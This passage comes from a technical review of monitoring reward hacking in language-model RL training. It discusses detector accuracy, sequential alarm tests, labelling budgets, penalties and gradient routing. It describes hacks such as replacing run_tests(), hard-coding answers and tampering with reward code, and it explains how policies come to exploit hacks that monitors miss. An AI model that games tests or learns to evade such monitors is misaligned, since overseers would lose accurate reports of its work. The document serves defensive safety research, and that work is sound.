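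The same four detectors were right on at least 98% of transcripts about tampering with the reward code. Their accuracy fell to 79–92% when a model hard-coded answers or otherwise gamed a test. It was only 54–72% when a model manipulated the surrounding system, for example by changing a time limit, though that group has at most 43 transcripts. GPT-5 Nano was instead weak on tampering, where it was right on only 58% of transcripts.

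The gains from training a detector on known hacks often failed to transfer to new datasets. A small Qwen model's AUROC on open-ended transcripts rose from 0.783 to 0.997 when the training data included the same datasets as the test. When Quan and colleagues tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training, the average rose only from 0.859 to 0.895, and on one dataset it fell by 0.14. The detector had probably learned the style of particular datasets along with the signs of hacking. A new training run is like an unseen dataset, so the smaller gain is more realistic.

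Accuracy on these transcripts is also a poor guide to precision early in a run, when hacks are rare. Judging by its figures, Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 90% of the hacks. If 100 of 10,000 rollouts were hacks, it would flag 90 of them and about 350 honest rollouts, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

Detector errors matter less when we monitor the share of rollouts flagged. If 10% of rollouts become hacks, that share should rise from 3.5% to about 12%, which is easy to see in a batch of 256. But this assumes that the detector's error rates stay constant as the policy changes. Hacking tends to violate this assumption, known as label shift.

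The transcripts also differ from what a policy produces in training. About 85% come from datasets that elicited the hacks on purpose, for example by instructing a model to cheat, and such hacks may be easier to recognise than those that emerge in training. None of the policies had adapted to the detector. A single transcript also can't show that a harmless-looking habit has spread, and RHDA found the friendly endings by detecting that kind of spread.

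### Methods that these tests leave out

None of these three studies tested ATC, PAPE or D3M, the estimators designed for deployed classifiers. The outlier test of Miao and colleagues comes closest to a direct trial, though its labels came from GPT-4. The evidence for or against the other estimators is therefore mostly theory and results on image and tabular data.

The policies in CHERRL and the exact-oracle study had about 4 billion parameters, and the experimenters knew which flaws they had planted. Simple text patterns could identify CHERRL's planted features, which made them easier to detect for an agent that counts patterns. A larger policy might find a flaw that nobody planted and exploit it without repeating a phrase that such an agent could count.

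Planted biases would also give disagreement methods an unfair advantage. CHERRL adds its bonus to one reward, so any other judge would lack the bias and disagree with the inflated score. With natural errors, several scorers often make the same mistake. For example, the recall verifier would also have given the padded explanation with eight features a score of 1.00, although the explanation's true reward was 0.55.

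## When should an alarm sound, and what should follow it?

RHDA reads the log of a finished run once, but a live monitor checks for hacking at every training step. If it runs 400 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, a run without hacking will set off four false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. D3M's threshold has the same weakness because it limits false alarms per check, not per run.

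To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 1%, the Bonferroni correction would require a false-alarm rate of 0.0025% for each of the 400 checks, which would make each check much less sensitive. Engineers would also have to fix the number of checks in advance, so the guarantee would no longer hold if they extended the run.

### Tests that stay valid at every step

Sequential tests avoid both problems. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), their evidence stays valid no matter when or why testing stops. Many work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

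Suppose a detector flags 5% of rollouts before training. During training, an engineer starts with one imaginary dollar, doubles it for each flagged rollout and multiplies it by 18/19 for each unflagged one. If the rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that one dollar placed on fair bets ever grows to 1/α dollars is at most α. If the rate stays at 5%, an alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding, however often the engineer checks. If the rate rises to 10% when betting begins, the wealth reaches $100 after roughly 220 rollouts, which is less than one training step of 256 rollouts.

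The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before. Sixteen rollouts from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so it is safer to bet once per prompt than once per rollout. The test detects only a rise in flags, which can also come from new behaviour that isn't reward hacking.

### A label-free test for harmful shifts

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) designed a sequential test that should react only when a model makes more errors. It extends a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needs the correct label for every new input. The new method works as follows:

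1. Train a second model, the *error estimator*, on labelled data to predict how large the monitored model's error will be on a given input.
2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold for the true error and one for the estimated error. An input counts as flagged if its estimated error is above the second threshold. The researchers chose the pair that caught the most high-error inputs while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
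3. In deployment, track the running share of flagged inputs, and subtract the share of reference inputs that were flagged despite a low error.
4. Raise an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the reference share of high errors, plus a tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that hold at all steps simultaneously with a chosen probability.

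The estimator can be poor as long as it roughly ranks inputs by error. In tests on tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average estimated error detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from other states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts.

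The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that, on average over time, the share of inputs flagged despite a low error does not exceed its reference level. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of their experiments, although when it failed, the share was often less than one percentage point above the reference level.

A policy in training can violate this assumption much more severely. Suppose the monitored model is the scorer, and it misjudges 10% of reference rollouts. The estimator flags 8% of these rollouts, including 2% that the scorer judged correctly. If the estimator later flags 20% of the policy's rollouts, the method subtracts the 2% of false flags and concludes that the scorer misjudges at least 18%. But if 14 of those 20 percentage points are honest solutions that only look unfamiliar, the flagged errors still make up 6% of rollouts,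 as they did in the reference set, and the alarm is false.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If 40% of rollouts are hacks that the estimator rates as safe, the flagged share may not rise at all, in which case no alarm sounds even though the assumption and the guarantee both hold.

Averaging from the start of the run delays the alarm. Suppose the scorer's true error rate jumps from 10% to 40% at step 300 and the alarm threshold is 15%. Even with perfect knowledge of the errors, the running average doesn't reach 15% until step 360. The engineer's imaginary wealth is also slow to respond, because it shrinks during quiet steps and then has to recover. Restarting the test every 50 steps fixes this. With eight starts in a run, the alarm level for the bets rises from $100 to $800, which takes only about 100 more rollouts to reach.

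### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Amoukou and colleagues' method assumes that the monitored model is fixed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to classifiers that update themselves on the unlabelled inputs they receive. The extended method uses the classifier's own uncertainty in place of an error estimator. After every update, it chooses a new uncertainty threshold using the same 1,000 labelled reference images.

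The resulting alarm stayed silent on unchanged images and went off within 25 steps on very noisy ones. It also went off when the researchers made a classifier collapse into giving every image the same label. That case was probably easier than reward hacking, because a collapsed classifier also fails on the labelled reference images. A hack that is absent from the reference set would not affect the new threshold. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption still requires labels from the new data.

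Another family of tests ranks each new error among the earlier ones and counts unusually high ranks as evidence of a change. These tests are valid only if the errors are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Premise Is the Problem* that this condition easily fails in forecasting, because successive 96-step forecasts share most of their targets. In a simulation with no harmful change, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

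Learning without reward hacking would also break exchangeability, because later rollouts are supposed to differ from earlier ones. *WATCH* (2025) adapts exchangeability tests to mild shifts so that they react only to severe ones, but learning to solve new problems can be a severe shift.

Han and colleagues also found that a monitor can miss a change when the model it tracks keeps updating. Their forecaster adapted so quickly to a lasting change that its errors soon looked normal. When a detector tracked the updated forecaster's errors, it raised an alarm within 960 steps in none of 45 runs. When it tracked a frozen copy's errors, it raised one within the same limit in 28 of 45. A reward model that engineers refit during training might adapt to a hack in the same way, so it makes sense to keep a frozen one for comparison.

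### How to spend a hundred labels

A few trusted labels per check can replace the assumptions about the estimator. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label most of the data and a small sample of true labels to measure and remove that model's bias. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, as long as every round includes some true labels.

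Reviewers can also choose which rollouts to label, as long as they choose at random with known probabilities. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives the estimate as

average of [f(x) + (y − f(x)) × ξ/π(x)],

where f(x) is the cheap prediction, y the true label, π(x) the probability of choosing the item for labelling, and ξ is 1 if it was chosen and 0 if not. Since ξ/π(x) averages 1, the errors in f cancel on average.

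Suppose a scorer accepts 1,000 rollouts from one checkpoint. A second judge disputes 100 of them and agrees with the scorer on the other 900. The engineers don't know it, but 70 of the disputed rollouts and 54 of the undisputed ones are hacks, so the true hack rate is 12.4%. They can label only 100 rollouts.

If they label all 100 disputed rollouts, they find 70 hacks but learn nothing about the other 900. Assuming that those are clean would give an estimate of 7%. Suppose they instead label a random 50 from each group, and find 35 hacks among the disputed rollouts and 3 among the undisputed. They can then correct the second judge's count of 100. Each of the 15 disputed rollouts that turned out to be honest represents 2 rollouts, so they subtract 30. Each of the 3 undisputed hacks represents 18, so they add 54. The estimate is 100 − 30 + 54 = 124 hacks, or 12.4%. Other random samples would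 give different estimates, but their average would be 12.4%.

| How the 100 labels are spent | Hacks found, on average | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 disputed | 70 | No valid estimate |
| 100 at random from all 1,000 | 12 | 3.1 points |
| 50 disputed, 50 undisputed | 38 | 3.0 points |
| 18 disputed, 82 undisputed | 17 or 18 | 2.5 points |

Labeling mostly rollouts where the signals agree gives the most precise estimate, because that group is nine times as large as the disputed group and even a small error rate there has a large effect on the estimate. Labeling disputed rollouts is a better way to find examples of the hack. Splitting the labels evenly between the two groups is a reasonable compromise, since it finds three times as many hacks as a simple random sample and the estimate is no less precise.

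Labelling 100 rollouts takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each, so an audit every 20 steps of a 400-step run would take about 330 hours. The standard errors in the table apply to a single audit, so an engineer who may stop after any audit needs a sequential version, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). In the example, the scorer and the second judge both miss the 54 undisputed hacks, and only the random sample reveals them.

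### After the alarm

Pausing the run to inspect it is the safest first response, because the alarm may be false and a pause does no damage. Automatic responses can do harm. In the forecasting experiments of Han and colleagues, one such response reset part of the model's internal state. Under immediate feedback, 60 of 450 runs diverged with the full set of responses, but only one diverged without the reset.

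If the inspection confirms hacking, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint, perhaps the one where the self-internalization gap peaked. This removes what the policy has learned about the hack since then, but training still rewards hacking. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking. If engineers kept restarting such a run until the alarm stayed silent, they would end up with a policy whose hacking the monitor had missed. A restart therefore makes sense only if they also change the scorer, the tasks or the training method.

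Repairing the scorer is the best of these changes when the flaw is known and easy to fix. For example, giving the grading function a random name would close the run_tests() loophole with almost no effort. But a repair doesn't close loopholes that no one has found yet.

Changing the tasks can also help against unknown hacks. When Wong and colleagues used an easier set of problems, hacking appeared in six of ten unmonitored runs instead of all ten, and it began 70 steps later on average. In SimHack, starting with easy problems made hacking begin earlier, but SimHack's orders only postponed the hard problems, while Wong and colleagues replaced many of them. In both cases, hacking spread more easily when few honest solutions competed with it.

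### Penalising or dropping what a detector flags

Engineers can also use a detector to change what the policy learns, without changing the scorer. To find out what makes a detector good at this, Wong and colleagues compared two realistic monitors with simulated ones. The realistic monitors were a judge, Qwen3 235B, and a probe trained on other kinds of deception. The simulated monitors used the true labels with some flipped at random, which made them 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. A flagged rollout lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earns.

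The model still hacked in most runs with the realistic monitors. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat them at both suppressing hacking and improving real performance, even though the realistic monitors were at least as accurate before training.

The expected rewards help explain this. When hacking broke out, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average before penalties. On validation data, the judge was right 86% of the time. It caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other responses.

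| Monitor | Expected reward for a hack | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, as measured before training | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The judge missed a third of the hacks, so a hack was worth slightly more than an honest attempt at the start of training. A detector's overall accuracy can hide this. Based on the table, though, the judge should still have done better than the 70% monitor, and it didn't. The remaining difference probably comes from the pattern of the errors. A real detector makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so training can reinforce whatever it misses, which can't happen when the errors are random. A detector that influences the reward therefore tends to lose accuracy during training.

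A judge's accuracy measured beforehand is a poor predictor of how fast this happens. Qwen3 235B and a more capable judge, GLM 5.1, were about equally accurate on the validation data. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

A larger penalty suppresses more hacking, but it can also outweigh the reward for solving the task. When penalties were proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with policies that returned only wrong answers.

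Dropping flagged rollouts from the update puts less pressure on the detector than penalizing them, but it can fail even when the detector is perfect. Wong and colleagues removed every true hack using the correct labels, and hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. Their definition counts a program as a hack only if it replaces run_tests(), passes its own test and doesn't solve the problem. Programs that replaced the function and solved the problem stayed in the data, so training kept rewarding the replacement. A detector used for dropping rollouts should therefore flag the act itself, whether or not the program is correct. Even then, dropping a hack doesn't make it less likely, whereas a penalty does.

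Detectors did help once Wong and colleagues lowered the detection thresholds, used easier tasks and chose a stronger judge. In a medical chat environment where the policy could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes reduced hacking by 23 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, and did not hurt real performance. In a biography-writing task, the rate at which invented facts earned reward fell by 86 percentage points with the improved judge but by only 9 with an improved probe.

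### Confining hacks to removable parameters

GRAFT uses a detector to decide where the model stores what it learns, and leaves the reward unchanged. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues add two sets of new neurons to each layer of the model, one to keep and one to discard. Training then works like this:

1. The policy produces rollouts with both sets active.
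2. A rollout that the monitor doesn't flag updates both sets.
3. A flagged rollout updates only the set to discard, at twice the usual strength.
4. Alongside this, the set to keep trains alone on separate tasks that can't be hacked, so that it learns to work without the other.
5. After training, the engineers delete the set to discard.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles and could cheat in three ways, of which the monitor detected only one. With a penalty, the policy gave up the detected hack but used an undetected one in about 26% of rollouts. With GRAFT, the policy used the detected hack in up to 38% of rollouts during training, and hacking of every kind fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted the extra neurons. Its solve rate was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers deleted the same neurons but had not routed the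 flagged updates to them, the policy still hacked in about 22% of rollouts.

The undetected hacks probably never spread because the detected one already earned full reward, so the policy had little to gain from another. But penalising the detected hack makes an undetected one the option that earns the most reward. In six toy environments, policies trained by penalising or dropping flagged rollouts used undetected hacks almost exclusively.

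A larger test used supervised fine-tuning on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained hacks, and the monitor had labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the resulting Qwen3-32B model to cheat, it didn't hack in any of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time. Each method was trained only once, and without that prompt most methods did about equally well.

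GRAFT has its own drawbacks. It needs a monitor that catches at least some of the hacking, and the policy has no hack-free rollouts left to learn from if it comes to hack in every one. Some useful skills may also end up in the neurons that engineers delete. Tasks known to be free of hacks may be hard to find, and without them performance fell almost to zero in two of the toy environments. The monitors were simple rules, and the researchers chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice in production.

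### Which signals to keep out of training

Leaving detected hacks rewarded can do harm beyond the task itself. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack production coding tasks also became willing to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious actors and fake agreement with their training. Preventing the hacking was one of three remedies that worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced part of this result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. This wider harm therefore seems to depend on the set-up, but engineers can't count on avoiding it.

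Keeping every signal out of training is too cautious. A precise check for a known act, such as defining run_tests(), belongs in the scorer because it leaves little room for error and removes the reward for that hack. Judges and probes with unknown blind spots are more useful for GRAFT or for alarms. Ward, Hu and colleagues suggest that when several monitors are available, some should contribute to the reward and others should only direct updates.

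Engineers should also keep at least one detector out of both, though this doesn't fully protect it. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge, three other judges that had no influence on the reward also became less accurate. Engineers therefore need people to audit random samples of current rollouts to check whether the detector still works.
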